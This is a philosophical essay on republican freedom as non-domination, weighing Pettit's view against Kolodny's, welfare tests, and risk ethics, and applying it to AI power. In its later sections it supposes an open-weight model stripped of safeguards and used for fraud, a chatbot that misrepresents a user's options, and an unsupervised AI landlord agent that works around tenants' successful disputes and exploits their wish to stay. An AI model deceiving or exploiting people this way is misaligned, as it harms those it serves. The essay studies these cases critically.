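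Niko Kolodny, who would rather ground political complaints in inferiority than in domination, reaches the same conclusion from two premises. As Pettit reports it, the first is that any will can dominate, including that of a group or a state. The second is that a will that can encroach on you dominates you, however firmly it restrains itself. Every protector is then a further threat. If the police guard you from your neighbours, the police and the neighbours could still join forces against you, and adding another guardian only enlarges the possible coalition. Kolodny concludes that the premises "close off all avenues of escape" from domination.

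### What an existing agent can do

Pettit's reply relies on his distinction between an employer who can already dismiss a worker and an investor who may one day buy the firm. It is possible *for* the employer to interfere with her, but only possible *that* the investor will gain the power to do so. People who might combine but haven't, and someone who already exists but lacks the means to interfere, also pose only a risk of domination. When someone already has the power to interfere with you, you have a further complaint, which does not shrink as interference becomes less likely.

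Lovett and Pettit apply the distinction between capable and merely potential teams to a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could attack her together, though none could do it alone. Even if two of them would both like to, they cannot do it at will while neither knows about the other. Each would have to know that the other wanted to, and know that the other knew it, and both would need an obvious plan, such as a time and a place along her route. They also can't easily find each other, because in a healthy society a man who asks his neighbours to help him attack a jogger is likely to end up isolated. Only a capable team, one that needs nothing more than the shared wish to attack, would dominate her. These two men need more than that, so they are a merely potential team.

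This gives plausible results in some ordinary cases. A black customer walks into a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, and every white customer knows that if one of them orders him out, the rest will back it up. They dominate him before anyone has said a word. If the same number of strangers in a café today have no such understanding, they do not dominate whoever comes in. Lovett later called groups like the white customers latent teams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the idea to distinguish the professor, who can safely ignore the chance that his students will rush the lectern, from a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet.

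It also answers Simpson's argument about governments. Citizens who know that others will support a protest against an unconstitutional act are a capable team for that purpose. Lovett and Pettit think the norms that make this possible would also make it harder to mobilise the same people against a random individual, because anyone who tried would attract condemnation. That is plausible for a random individual but less reassuring for an unpopular minority, since people who are practised at protesting together can also do it for bad reasons. Lovett and the political scientist Sean Ingham also argue that the conflict between popular control and freedom from domination is only apparent (Ingham and Lovett 2019).

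Kolodny objects that ignorance of one's power is hardly an external constraint, and that people will probably discover the power they have. Pettit grants the second point, but says that until they do, domination is likely and has not yet begun. This reply is consistent, but it has a surprising consequence. Suppose most residents of a town would privately support driving out a certain family, but each believes he is alone in this. Then a newspaper publishes a poll showing how many agree. On Pettit's view, the family becomes dominated the day the poll appears, although nobody's feelings about them have changed. This is easier to accept than it sounds, because any resident can now start an effort to drive the family out, which he could not have done the day before.

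A group that is nearly ready to act is a harder case. In Simpson's story there are only three masters, and any two could reach an understanding in a minute. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave has good reason to fear them, but say that he fears a power that is likely to form rather than one that exists, so the masters do not dominate him until they reach that understanding. But Lovett's later definition of a latent team, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, includes groups that have solved their coordination problems and groups that are about to. On that definition the three masters may already dominate the slave. The later definition is better, because it would be odd to tell someone that he is free when a single conversation is all that separates him from an attack.

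### Thresholds and distant threats

Distinguishing existing agents from possible ones rules out most crowds as dominators, but not the driver or the pharmacist, who already exist and know what they could do. For these cases, republicans rely on the eyeball test, which requires only that people have no good reason for fear or deference. Because of licensing, prescription records and criminal law, most people have no good reason to fear their pharmacist or defer to them out of fear. Pettit also accepts that some powers are too trivial to need a legal remedy.

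The words "good reason" make the eyeball test less subjective than its name suggests. Fear alone does not prove domination, since a timid man who trembles before a powerless clerk is not dominated by the clerk. Nor does a slave stop being a slave because she defiantly stares her master down. People can also have good reason to defer to someone for other reasons, such as wanting that person's affection. Lovett and Pettit compare the test to checking whether a child's spots have gone, which shows whether the child has recovered from measles only if you already know that measles was the cause. Similarly, the test measures whether protection against a power is adequate only once one has established that somebody has the power.

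Philosophers disagree about whether a power makes people unfree if it is so remote that nobody feels it. Gerald Gaus imagines a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept some nuclear missiles during the 1990s and maintained them as a hobby. The general never meant to fire them, and Gaus had never heard of him. If the general dominated him, Gaus became freer on the day the general gave the missiles up, which Gaus finds absurd. Lovett and McCammon can avoid this result by saying that the general has no social relationship with his potential victims. Bryan rejects that reply in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* (2021), because people who learned about the general would have a reason to appease him. Bryan accepts that the general makes people unfree and argues that this is not absurd, since the case reveals weaknesses in the institutions that should protect people,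 such as lax control of nuclear material and poor international monitoring, which governments can repair.

Bryan limits which remote threats count. The interference must come from someone's intentional action, which rules out earthquakes, and it must threaten a person's standing as a citizen. It must also be possible without a wholesale change in human psychology or the laws of nature. Many threats still meet these conditions. Paul Sagar points out that OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, could raise its prices sharply at any time, and he finds it implausible that this possibility makes everyone in the world unfree. Bryan answers that republicans should accept that it does and regard the global economy as badly in need of reform.

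Bryan is right about the general, whose power was real and unchecked. But it follows that most people alive today are dominated by somebody in some respect, so we learn little about how serious a harm is from the fact of domination alone. We also need to know the degree of domination. Lazar lists four things that make it worse: it is harder to leave, the power to interfere is greater, more choices are open to interference, and those choices are more important. OPEC can make your life more expensive, but it has no power over whom you marry. A husband under the old marriage laws had power over nearly everything his wife did, and she could hardly leave.

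Simpson doubts that appealing to degrees of domination helps much, because a mob can form quickly and do terrible things. On the republican view, its reluctance to act does not lessen the domination. His point holds where people have reason to expect others to join them. Otherwise, the difficulty of coordinating is a real obstacle that does not depend on anyone's kindness.

### Small powers that add up

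The replies so far try to stop minor or remote powers from counting for too much, but Lazar worries that such powers may count for too little. He borrows Tom O'Shea's term "micro-domination" for cases where a person is subject to many powers that each matter little but together matter greatly. O'Shea describes a psychiatric inpatient whose nurses decide when she may use the phone, whom she may spend time with, and similar routine matters. No single decision does serious damage, but together they are stifling, and the patient and the nurses are no longer equals.

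Lazar asks us to imagine a committee of Pettit's followers auditing the hospital. They list the nurses' powers and apply the eyeball test to each. A patient can probably look a nurse in the eye if the nurse decides when dinner is, or when the patient goes to bed. The committee approves every item on the list and so misses the domination that the powers create together. It can make the same mistake by judging a power over too short a time. A factory manager who assigns a worker the most repetitive task for a week does her no lasting injury, but the power to do so every week for thirty years can cripple her.

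A committee that looked at whole relationships over many years would judge better, and Lazar concedes that Pettit could accept its verdict. Lazar therefore objects less to Pettit's definition than to using thresholds as a practical guide. Nobody can know in advance how long a patient will stay in hospital or a worker in a job, so an auditor often cannot tell a harmless power from one that will cause harm gradually.

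The usual republican remedy, a right to complain, also works badly here. Lazar compares it to a fire alarm the victim has to set off. Complaining takes time and invites retaliation, and no single petty decision is worth the trouble, so victims stay silent while the decisions pile up. He cites a 2017 ruling in which the UK Supreme Court found that higher fees for employment tribunals had especially deterred claims for small sums. He recommends unannounced inspections, cheaper and anonymous complaints, and above all giving people a vote in how their workplaces and other institutions are run, which lets them object to the whole pattern at once.

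Lazar is also less troubled than McCammon by definitions of domination that include trivial cases. He describes well-paid bankers who fawn on their boss all year in the hope of a bigger bonus. He thinks it reasonable to say that the boss dominates them and that nobody should care very much. He warns against trusting our sense of which relationships are innocent, since earlier republicans who complained of being treated like slaves often saw nothing wrong with slavery. It is safer to count small powers as domination and grade their seriousness than to exclude them by definition, which means domination can be common without always being grave.

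### A model that anyone can download

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a capable AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. Users soon learn to remove its safeguards. Anyone could then use the model to break into your accounts, imitate your voice on the phone to your bank, and write to your employer in your name, even if nobody has done so yet.

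The reply in the jogger case does not help much here. Attacking her took two people, and neither could safely look for a partner. With the model, one person can do what used to take a gang, without revealing his intentions to anyone who might refuse or report him. The remaining question is what particular people can already do.

Someone who has never heard of the model, or has no machine that could run it, has no power over you yet. He might acquire the means, which Pettit classes as a risk of domination. Someone who has the model running and knows what it can do resembles Gaus's general with a smaller arsenal. He need not have heard of you, just as the general had not heard of Gaus, as long as he could pick you out if he wanted to. A third person has not downloaded the model but knows she could have it working by this evening. She is nearly ready, like the three masters, but she needs nobody's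 agreement. An employer who has to find the right form before he can dismiss a worker already has the power to dismiss her. Likewise, this third person already has power over you if the remaining steps are few, known to her and entirely up to her. She does not yet have that power if the steps would take a year of study or hardware she cannot afford.

Having the power is still not enough for domination, because something may check it. Almost anyone can buy a kitchen knife, and most people can look knife owners in the eye, thanks to the police, the courts and the near certainty that a known attacker would suffer for it. So a good deal depends on whether the protection against the model is comparable. A simple formula separates the things that matter. For any one person, the chance that they will use the model against you is

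*P*(they have the power) × *P*(they want to, if they have it) × *P*(they succeed, if they want to)

Suppose ten thousand people have the model running, each has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to target you this year, and an attempt would succeed nine times in ten. The chance that somebody harms you this year is then about 0.9 per cent. It would fall to about 0.05 per cent if banks and email providers improved their defences until only one attempt in twenty succeeded, or if the defences stayed as they were and people became eighteen times less likely to want to hurt you. On the welfare test, the two improvements are worth the same if the attacks would be equally damaging. On the non-domination test, improving the defences is much better, because otherwise any of the ten thousand who changed their minds could still attack you with a nine-in-ten chance of success.

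On the day of its release, then, the model creates a risk of domination and need not yet dominate anyone. Domination begins, without any attack and whether or not you know about it, once all of the following are true:

1. Some person or organised group has the model working, or could get it working in a few steps that depend on nobody else.
2. They know that they could use it against people like you.
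3. They could use it to interfere in a basic liberty, such as managing your money or communicating with other people.
4. The available defences and legal remedies would not protect you adequately against someone determined to do it.

Lazar's four measures determine how serious the domination is. A stranger who could at most disrupt your email for an afternoon has very little power over you. But if he could have the model interfere in a hundred minor ways every day, an auditor who examined each interference separately would make the same mistake as the hospital committee.

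Once a company publishes a model, it cannot recall the copies people have, so protection has to come mainly from better defences and from laws that investigators can enforce. The company could instead keep the model on its own servers and cut off anyone who misused it. Far fewer people could then use the model against you, but the company still could, and its good intentions would not count as a check.

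## Whether domination is bad when nobody is worse off

If a company keeps a powerful model on its own servers, never misuses it, and leaves everyone living well, it is not obvious what anyone has to complain about. Republicans usually answer with the case of a slave whose master is kind. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, quotes the passages of *Republicanism* in which Pettit imagines one slave whose master happens to have a "kindly and non-interfering disposition" and another who is cunning or fawning enough to do whatever he likes. The kindly master is the better test, because the fawning slave pays for his latitude with constant flattery. As an objection to the welfare test, the argument runs:

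1. The slave of a kindly master can go through life without anyone interfering with her. She can live as well as a free person and expect to go on doing so.
2. She is nevertheless unfree, and her unfreedom is a serious evil.
3. On the welfare test, nothing is seriously wrong with the situation of someone who lives that well and has such good prospects.
4. So the welfare test misses a serious evil.

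Pettit designed the case to show that freedom is more than the absence of interference, so he needs to claim only that the slave is unfree. Anyone who uses the case against the welfare test must also claim that her unfreedom is a serious evil. A republican who says that the evil the test misses is domination must add that her situation is bad because of her master's power over her, and not because of something else about slavery. Critics have attacked all three claims.

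### A master who never interferes

Goldwater denies that anyone could be a slave without suffering interference. A prison wall interferes even with a prisoner who sits still all day, because it closes off choices. A law likewise interferes with people who never break it, so the law of slavery interferes with every slave all the time, whatever her master is like. Suppose a slave wants to practise another religion, denounce slavery in public, keep her children from being sold, or leave. If her master would stop her, he interferes with her. If he would let her do all of this, including stop being a slave, she is no longer a slave. She can seem free of interference only if she happens to want nothing he would refuse, in which case she is contented but still interfered with.

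Goldwater finds the same weakness in another of Pettit's examples, the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald has great legal power over his wife Nora, but he dotes on her and denies her nothing within the limits of what people of the time accepted from a banker's wife. Those limits matter because everything outside them was closed to her.

Goldwater is right about slavery and nineteenth-century marriage, but some powers leave every option open. An employer who could dismiss a worker for political speech, but lets her speak, has not taken any option away from her. She can change her religion, denounce him or resign, and he still has the power to dismiss her until she resigns. Goldwater also considers a prisoner surrounded by guards instead of walls, and accepts that the guards no longer make him unfree if they choose to let him go. But he can leave only because the guards have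 decided to let him, which is exactly the position that worries republicans.

Slavery is a poor test case for another reason. The philosopher Jake Zuehl, whom Pettit quotes, calls the wrongness of slavery and caste "heavily overdetermined". An owner can sell a slave or part her from her children, and the courts may give her no standing. So our conviction that her situation is terrible doesn't show how much of the evil lies in a power her master never uses. The director of the housing agency is a better test case. She can secretly override the benefits software, but she has sincerely resolved never to do so and never has. The claimants live exactly as they would if the override did not exist, so any complaint they have can only be about her power.

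### What the word "unfree" settles

People can agree on all the facts about a slave and still disagree about whether he is free. *Reaffirming the republican dilemma* discusses an example by Devon Cass in which a slave keeps his master's goodwill by deferring to her, and she lets him choose between apples and oranges. On the "pure negative" account of freedom, you are free to do something as long as nobody makes it physically impossible, so the slave is free to eat either. He still lacks the republican status of a free person, because she has the power to interfere. Both statements are true, but neither establishes whether lacking that status is a serious evil. So even if republicans are right about what "free" means, they have not yet shown that the welfare test misses anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists of domination more often assume that it is unjust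 than explain why, probably because their standard examples are so obviously unjust.

Much therefore depends on intuition, and it would help to know how far ordinary people share the republican one. Their answers may be hard to interpret, however. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people's moral views affect whether they say that someone caused an outcome or brought it about intentionally, and judgements about freedom may work the same way. If so, people who call the kindly master's slave unfree may be expressing their disapproval of slavery, and their answer would not independently support that disapproval. An informative experiment would describe the director's secret override to one group and the same agency without an override to another, then ask both groups how free the claimants are and how bad their situation is. Surveys about whether people would want a benevolent AI to run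 things need similar care.

### Counting unlikely interference

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the negative conception of liberty, think it can explain what is wrong with the slave's position without appealing to domination. *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (Carter and Shnayderman, 2018) sets out the explanation. Liberals count the interference that actually happens, and they also count interference that would follow if the person acted differently, weighted by its probability.

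Joel Feinberg compared a person's liberties to a network of railway lines, in which each choice opens some tracks and closes others. A fawning slave may be able to criticise his master or keep his comfortable room, but not both. Fewer combinations of actions are open to him than to a free person, so he is less free even if nobody ever uses force on him. The slave of a kindly master is also less free. Her master may turn unkind, sell her, or die and leave her to a crueller heir, so she is more likely than a free person to suffer interference later.

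Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson reach a similar view from a more ordinary case, which Goldwater recounts. A city forbids its residents to paint their houses white. The ban affects a homeowner's freedom long before a constable comes to enforce it, so freedom cannot be only the absence of actual interference. But it would be premature to worry merely because a constable could come. Goodin and Jackson conclude that freedom is the absence of *probable* external impediments.

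The welfare test already includes expected losses, so a defender of the test can use the same reasoning. Real slaves face a high risk of terrible treatment, which is very serious on the welfare test. Almost no slave who ever lived could expect to go on living as well as a free person. The welfare test and the non-domination standard will also often lead to the same practical advice because, as Kramer points out, anyone who wants to make oppression unlikely will usually do best to stop people from accumulating the power to oppress.

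For the two views to disagree, the master must be almost certain never to interfere. Carter and Shnayderman spell out what this would take:

1. The master is extremely unlikely to interfere, whatever the slave does.
2. The master is extremely unlikely to sell the slave or give her away.
3. The master is extremely unlikely to die without having arranged for her release.
4. For some private reason, the master still declines to free her.

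They call this case "mind-bogglingly unrealistic" and accept that such a slave could be virtually as free as anyone else. We have good reason to distrust our reactions to her, because it is hard to imagine her without also imagining the dangers of real slavery. The director's case is less strange, since officials and companies often have powers that they are very unlikely to use and have never got round to giving up.

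Carter and Shnayderman argue against a theory by Christian List and Laura Valentini, on which a constraint makes a person unfree if it occurs in a nearby possible world, even if it is very improbable. They test the theory against the Patriot Act, which gave the American government wide powers of surveillance and detention.

They compare the Act's effect on Joe, a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota, with its effect on Musa, a young Muslim from Pakistan who studies nuclear physics in the United States. On List and Valentini's theory, the Act reduces both men's freedom equally. On the liberal view, it reduces Musa's much more, because officials are far more likely to use their powers on him.

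Republicans can accept this difference because they treat the probability of interference and the power to interfere as separate grounds for complaint. If the Act's powers are unchecked, Musa is much more likely than Joe to face interference, but both are subject to the power. This seems a better description than either of the other two because it explains why Musa has more to fear without implying that Joe has almost nothing to object to. Joe's safety still depends on officials remaining uninterested in people like him.

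### A town with one payments company

The welfare and non-domination tests can give different results, as in the following example with invented numbers. The residents of a town receive their wages and pay their bills through one company's automated system, and they must choose between two arrangements.

- **Unchecked power:** The company can freeze anyone's account whenever it likes, without giving a reason. Each resident has a 2 per cent chance each year of a freeze that costs her 10 units of welfare.
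- **Contestable rule:** The company can freeze an account only on published grounds, which residents vote on and can challenge before an independent panel. Wrongful freezes practically never happen, but the panel and its paperwork cost every resident 1 unit a year for certain.

The expected loss from the unchecked power is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units a year, a fifth of the loss under the rule. On the welfare test, the residents should therefore leave the company's power unchecked. The same is true over a working life of forty years. A resident then has about a 55 per cent chance of at least one freeze, but her expected loss is only 8 units, compared with a certain loss of 40 under the rule.

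On the non-domination test, the residents should choose the rule. The company has power over a basic liberty, managing one's own money, and nobody outside the company can check that power. The rule takes something from everybody every year, but it does not dominate the residents, because they control its terms.

The addition claim requires some way to combine these considerations. If being under the company's power has a badness of its own, *d*, then

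badness of the unchecked power per year = *p* × 10 + *d*

where *p* is the yearly chance of a freeze. The residents should pay for the rule if this comes to more than 1.

| Yearly chance of a freeze | Expected loss from the unchecked power | Better on the welfare test | Better on the non-domination test | Value of *d* above which the rule is better overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.2 | Rule | Rule | 0, or no extra weight |
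| 2% | 0.2 | Unchecked power | Rule | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | Unchecked power | Rule | 0.99 |
| 0%, because the company is unwilling | 0 | Unchecked power | Rule | 1 |

The two tests agree whenever the chance of a freeze is above 10 per cent. Below that they disagree, and as the chance falls, *d* has to justify more of the rule's cost, up to all of it when the chance is zero.

The size of *d* depends on why the chance is zero. In the table's last row, the company could still freeze any account but never will, so *d* is as large as before. If two independent banks had to approve every freeze, the company could no longer act at will, and both *d* and the risk would be zero. A resident who cares only about her welfare has no reason to prefer either situation.

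The stronger and weaker versions of the republican thesis treat *d* differently. On the replacement claim, only *d* counts, not the expected loss. On the strict version of the priority claim, *d* outweighs any loss of welfare. The residents should then choose the rule even if it left them 1,000 units a year worse off and the company had only a one-in-a-billion chance of ever freezing an account, which is very hard to believe. The addition claim requires only that *d* be more than zero, so it allows leaving the company alone if the panel would reduce welfare enough.

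A welfare theorist will say that *d* is zero and seems positive only because we don't believe the stated probabilities. This objection has some merit, because residents would have to estimate *p* from the company's record and stated intentions, and a change of management could suddenly make the estimate worthless. Even someone who thinks *d* is zero might therefore treat unchecked power as worse than the expected loss suggests. But this is a reason to be cautious about estimates of *p*, and it doesn't show that domination is bad in itself.

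### Fear, flattery and the value of independence

The example so far leaves out what it is like to live with the company's power. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, threw rocks at them and waved guns at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose father said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". The boy's mother complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the test. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that the companies testing such cars in Arizona dominated local people. The companies had moved their tests there from states with stricter safety rules, such as California, and neither they nor the state had to consult anyone who used the streets.

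Maheshwari and Nyholm list the effects of living under such a power, including fear, distress and helplessness. They also cite Elizabeth Cripps, who notes that people living with a risk may be unable to plan even in parts of their lives that the risk does not affect. All of these are losses of welfare on any of the main theories. In the payments example, if each resident lost more than 0.8 units a year through dread of a freeze and the care they take not to annoy the company, the rule would be better on the welfare test as well. The two tests therefore agree much more often than the case of the kindly master suggests.

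Fear is still a poor guide to who is under whose power, since it depends on what people believe. A false rumour that the company could freeze accounts would cause as much fear as a true one, and a company that really could freeze them would prevent the fear by keeping quiet. Secrecy seems to make claimants' situation worse, yet if fear were their only complaint, hiding the override well would be the best thing the director could do for them short of giving it up. A welfare theorist can reply that the harm comes from a greater risk of abuse, and usually that is right. But we have supposed that this director will never use the override, and claimants who found out about it would probably still object, both to the power and to her having hidden it.

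A defender of the welfare test could also deny that the slave or the claimants live as well as free people do. If independence from other people's wills is on the objective list, *d* is a quantity of welfare. The argument from the kindly master then fails because its first premise is false.

This reply works, but it weakens the republican position very little. Anyone who gives it accepts that an unused power can be bad for people who neither suffer from it nor mind it, which is the main point in dispute. The independence on the list also has to be independence from other people. A landslide that blocks the only road out of town restricts residents as much as a company that closes it, but only the company has them at its mercy. A list that includes this kind of independence therefore already includes the idea of domination.

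On preference theories, whether domination makes someone worse off depends on what she wants. If she wants not to be at anybody's mercy, another person's power over her frustrates that preference, and some preference theories count this against her well-being even if she never learns of the power. The contented slave has no such preference, so on preference theories her master's power does not in itself make her worse off.

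Rubel and colleagues doubt that freedom is good in itself, which is a reason to be careful about what goes on the list. They point out that people can use freedom to oppress others, as some Russian oligarchs have done, and that having too many options can make people anxious. They object only to shortfalls of freedom, so on their view lacking independence would count against a life, though having it would not be an extra good.

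### Inferiority instead of power

Niko Kolodny agrees that something is wrong between the slave and the kindly master, but thinks republicans misidentify it. He argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people have claims against inferiority. A 2024 review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains these as claims against being subordinate to others in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. According to Kolodny's essay *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, relations of inferiority are ongoing rather than single encounters, rank one party above the other, and hold only between individual, natural persons.

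As Pettit reports the theory, one person can be below another by being under their power, having less power over third parties, or getting less respect and courtesy from others for no good reason. The superior may respond to the difference by using his power or welcoming it, for instance by accepting gifts meant to placate him. The inferior may respond with fear, or with gratitude for being left alone. These inequalities are less objectionable when they are brief, limited in scope or easy to escape, when egalitarian rules govern them, or when the parties are equals at a deeper level. Kolodny traces our dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals.

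This explains the case of the kindly master well. His slave is grateful for his kindness, and both know that the master ranks above the slave. These are facts about the actual world, so Kolodny can say what is wrong with the relationship without mentioning anything the master might have done. By contrast, he accuses republicans of complaining only that the master behaves badly in some other possible world.

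Pettit's main answer is that having power is also a fact about the actual world. Goldwater, discussing prison walls, makes a similar point with the example of a glass, which is actually fragile even while nothing is breaking it. In the same way, the master is actually able to interfere with the slave while he leaves her alone. Kolodny himself accepts that someone's power over you consists partly in what they can do to you. Pettit also disputes Kolodny's claim that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" refer to rank. A master is someone with power over others, and Pettit expects a master's slaves to complain more about being vulnerable to that power than about ranking below him.

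The two diagnoses also suggest different remedies. If the problem is domination, laws that restrain husbands protect wives as long as they are effective, even if nobody's feelings change. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which make a person immune whether or not she knows she has them. But if the problem is inferiority, Pettit argues, it will be enough for Nora that Torvald bears her only goodwill and perhaps regrets the power the law gives him. Nora could also end her subordination by treating his power with indifference or defiance, so it would be at least morally desirable for her to do so, and people could blame her if she failed. Pettit thinks this makes the case for changing the law much too weak. He concludes only that inferiority is a different evil from domination, not that it is unimportant.

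This is a little unfair to Kolodny. He counts lower regard in society as a form of inferiority, and a law that publicly places wives under their husbands lowers every wife's standing, however much Torvald regrets it. A power that only its holder knows about distinguishes the two views more clearly. The director does not use or welcome her override, and claimants do not fear it or feel grateful that she leaves it unused, so it does not make them her inferiors in Kolodny's sense. On the republican view, they still have a complaint. If they learned of the override years later, they would probably be indignant, not just relieved that nothing had happened. Their indignation would be modest evidence for the republican view, though some of it would be about the secrecy.

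Kolodny holds that a person can be inferior only to another natural person, so on his view nobody can be subordinate to an AI system. He thinks it would be a kind of category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body such as the state, so when citizens complain of inferiority to the state, their complaint must be about the officials who make its decisions. Similarly, people could complain of being inferior to those who own or direct an AI system, but if nobody directed it, they could not complain of inferiority at all. Kolodny does allow that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable in some other way. The republican definition is not limited to natural persons, since it already covers states, companies and organised teams.

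Some republicans think that even this is too narrow. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi 2025) argues that Kolodny's objections lose some of their force against Dorothea Gädeke's structural account of domination. For Gädeke, another person's ability to interfere with you at will is domination only if it rests on a robust inequality of power in the structure of society. Icardi also claims that Gädeke can criticise a kind of unequal power that Kolodny's account leaves out, in which people are in an inferior position but have no identifiable superior. Kolodny takes up this claim in *Replies*. But Gädeke's account would not obviously help the claimants, because their complaint is about one official's override and not about a wider inequality.

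### A harm, a wrong or a risk

The director's override might be a harm, a wrong or a risk. A harm makes people worse off, a wrong violates a claim they have against somebody, and a risk is a chance of harm. A standard example in the philosophy of risk shows that an act can wrong someone and put them at risk without harming them. While you are asleep, a friend plays Russian roulette on you for fun. The chamber is empty and you never find out. You are no worse off, but your friend has plainly wronged you by exposing you to what Judith Thomson calls a pure risk, a risk that never results in injury.

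Maheshwari and Nyholm review several explanations of the wrong:

- Aaron James appeals to people's interest in controlling which risks they are exposed to.
- Rahul Kumar, writing about drunk drivers, appeals to the legitimate expectation that others will keep risks within acceptable limits.
- John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying traps in someone's path, which leaves her with fewer safe options even if she never steps on one.
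- Maria Paola Ferretti treats a risk as an actual interference with the options open to the person.

Maheshwari and Nyholm think that these accounts do not fully explain what is wrong with one person controlling another's safety. They propose that many wrongful risks are wrong because whoever imposes them has unchecked power over whoever bears them.

This account works well for Russian roulette and the tests in Arizona, where somebody did something risky, but domination doesn't require a risky act. A friend who owns a revolver, knows where you sleep and leaves the gun in its drawer has hardly imposed a risk on you. Republicans still say he dominates you if he could shoot you without being stopped or punished. Domination therefore isn't just risk-taking or risk, because the complaint about his power would remain even if the chance of his using it fell to almost nothing.

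Domination also doesn't require a wrongdoer. The director may have inherited the override from her predecessor and asked, without success, to have it removed. Pettit distinguishes having a complaint from having someone to blame. When a new technology makes people's hard-earned skills worthless, employers can exploit their need by offering contracts that leave them at the employer's mercy. Their need may be no one's fault, but they can still complain to the state, even if it was only a bystander, because it can remedy the situation.

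Domination is therefore best understood as a bad condition to be in, and it involves a wrong when someone who ought to remove the power fails to do so. A record of AI incidents that lists only who was hurt and who was at fault could leave it out. The claimants have lost nothing and the director has behaved perfectly, but the legislature still has a duty to give the claimants a system without a secret override.

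The case of the kindly master shows at most that *d* is more than zero, not how large it is. It therefore can't justify Maheshwari and Nyholm's view that a dominating imposition of risk is likely to be morally impermissible whatever its benefits. If testing self-driving cars in Chandler would prevent many deaths, the lack of consultation is a strong reason to give residents a say over the tests, but a much weaker reason to give up the cars. Likewise, the residents of the town with one payments company could reasonably pay 1 unit a year to end its power over them but refuse to pay 1,000.

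## Whether an AI system can dominate, or only the people behind it

In the cases so far, a person or a company has held the power. The director could override the benefits software, and the payments company could freeze accounts. But software now makes many decisions about people without anyone stepping in. Republicans hold that only agents can dominate, so an AI system may be able to dominate people itself if it is an agent. If it isn't, people who feel at its mercy must be at the mercy of someone else, or of nobody.

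### What makes something an agent

Pettit defines an agent as a system that can reliably bring about some goal across a range of circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. It need not always succeed, and the definition doesn't mention consciousness or feelings. A plan-making agent can handle a fairly open range of situations because it works out what each one requires and forms a plan to suit. A plan-taking agent has a ready-made plan for each of a limited number of situations and only has to recognise which one it is in.

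Pettit illustrates this with groups of people. A local council that tries to reduce dangers on the roads, in schools and on beaches is a plan-making agent. The life-savers it hires are a plan-taking agent, with one plan for a swimmer caught in a rip current and another for a swimmer with cramp. The council would dominate people if it had the power to discriminate against the residents of one district, and the life-savers would if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

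A dominator must also be aware of its power. Pettit does not explain what awareness would be in a machine, but on one reading in the spirit of his definition, a system is aware if it represents the fact that it could interfere with someone and can use that fact in choosing what to do.

A bank's credit-scoring formula multiplies an applicant's income, debts and payment history by fixed weights and adds up the results. It pursues no goal, and if a clerk misreads the score, the formula does nothing to correct him. If the bank connects it to software that refuses everyone who scores below 600, the combination looks a little more like the life-savers, but they dominate swimmers only if they have discretion. The software has none, because it cannot refuse someone who scores 700. It also has no representation of its own power. Any domination must come from whoever chooses the weights and the cut-off.

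A chatbot is a harder case. It can plan on a small scale, by steering a user towards one energy supplier whatever objections she raises, and it can interfere with her choice by misrepresenting her options. It can also describe how it might mislead her, and if such representations guide its behaviour, it arguably meets the awareness condition. But the company that runs a chatbot usually keeps a good deal of control over it. Hamilton describes how Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and how OpenAI ended the candidacy by blocking his access. An ordinary user can also close the window, so a chatbot has little power over her unless she relies on it for something she can't easily get elsewhere.

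Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to run two hundred flats at a profit and gives it access to his email, bank account and tenancy records. The agent sets rents, schedules repairs and decides whose lease to renew. When a tenant successfully disputes a rent rise, it looks for another way to make the profit. It may also take into account that a tenant with a child at the local school will put up with a lot to stay. If nobody checks what it does, it seems to meet all of Pettit's conditions for a dominator.

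*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. A system can therefore be an agent even while it is doing nothing. This definition suits republican theorists, who object to power even when nobody is using it. Such systems are also becoming an ordinary business product. The paper cites a 2025 survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99 per cent of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or building AI agents.

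### The precedent of companies

One might still suspect that calling a machine an agent is only a figure of speech. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people have the same suspicion about companies. "Microsoft intends to increase profits" could be shorthand for what its managers or shareholders intend. List thinks it is more than that, and argues as follows:

1. We cannot make sense of how some organised groups behave without treating them as agents with goals. Economists do this with firms, and scholars of international relations do it with states.
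2. If we cannot explain something's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it really has the property.
3. So we have provisional grounds for thinking that these groups really are agents.

List describes an agent as having states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. Sophisticated AI systems can meet these conditions. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with social instead of electronic hardware.

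It is hard for republicans to limit domination to human beings, because they already say that companies and states dominate people. Neither has a mind like a person's, so the lack of a human mind cannot by itself disqualify an AI system from dominating. A republican could reply that a company consists of people, but List argues that this makes it less separate from human beings than an AI system can be. A company's structure and its members' attitudes determine the company's own attitudes, whereas the designers of an AI system only influence it causally, as parents influence a child who grows up to make her own decisions. A company also stops acting if everyone in it stops work, while an AI system may continue.

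List writes about responsibility rather than domination, and worries that an autonomous system could do serious harm for which no person was fully responsible. He would therefore let such systems operate in high-stakes settings only if engineers made them capable of moral agency or someone had agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Republicans need not settle this dispute before deciding who dominates whom, because a mad king can dominate his subjects even if he is not responsible for anything he does.

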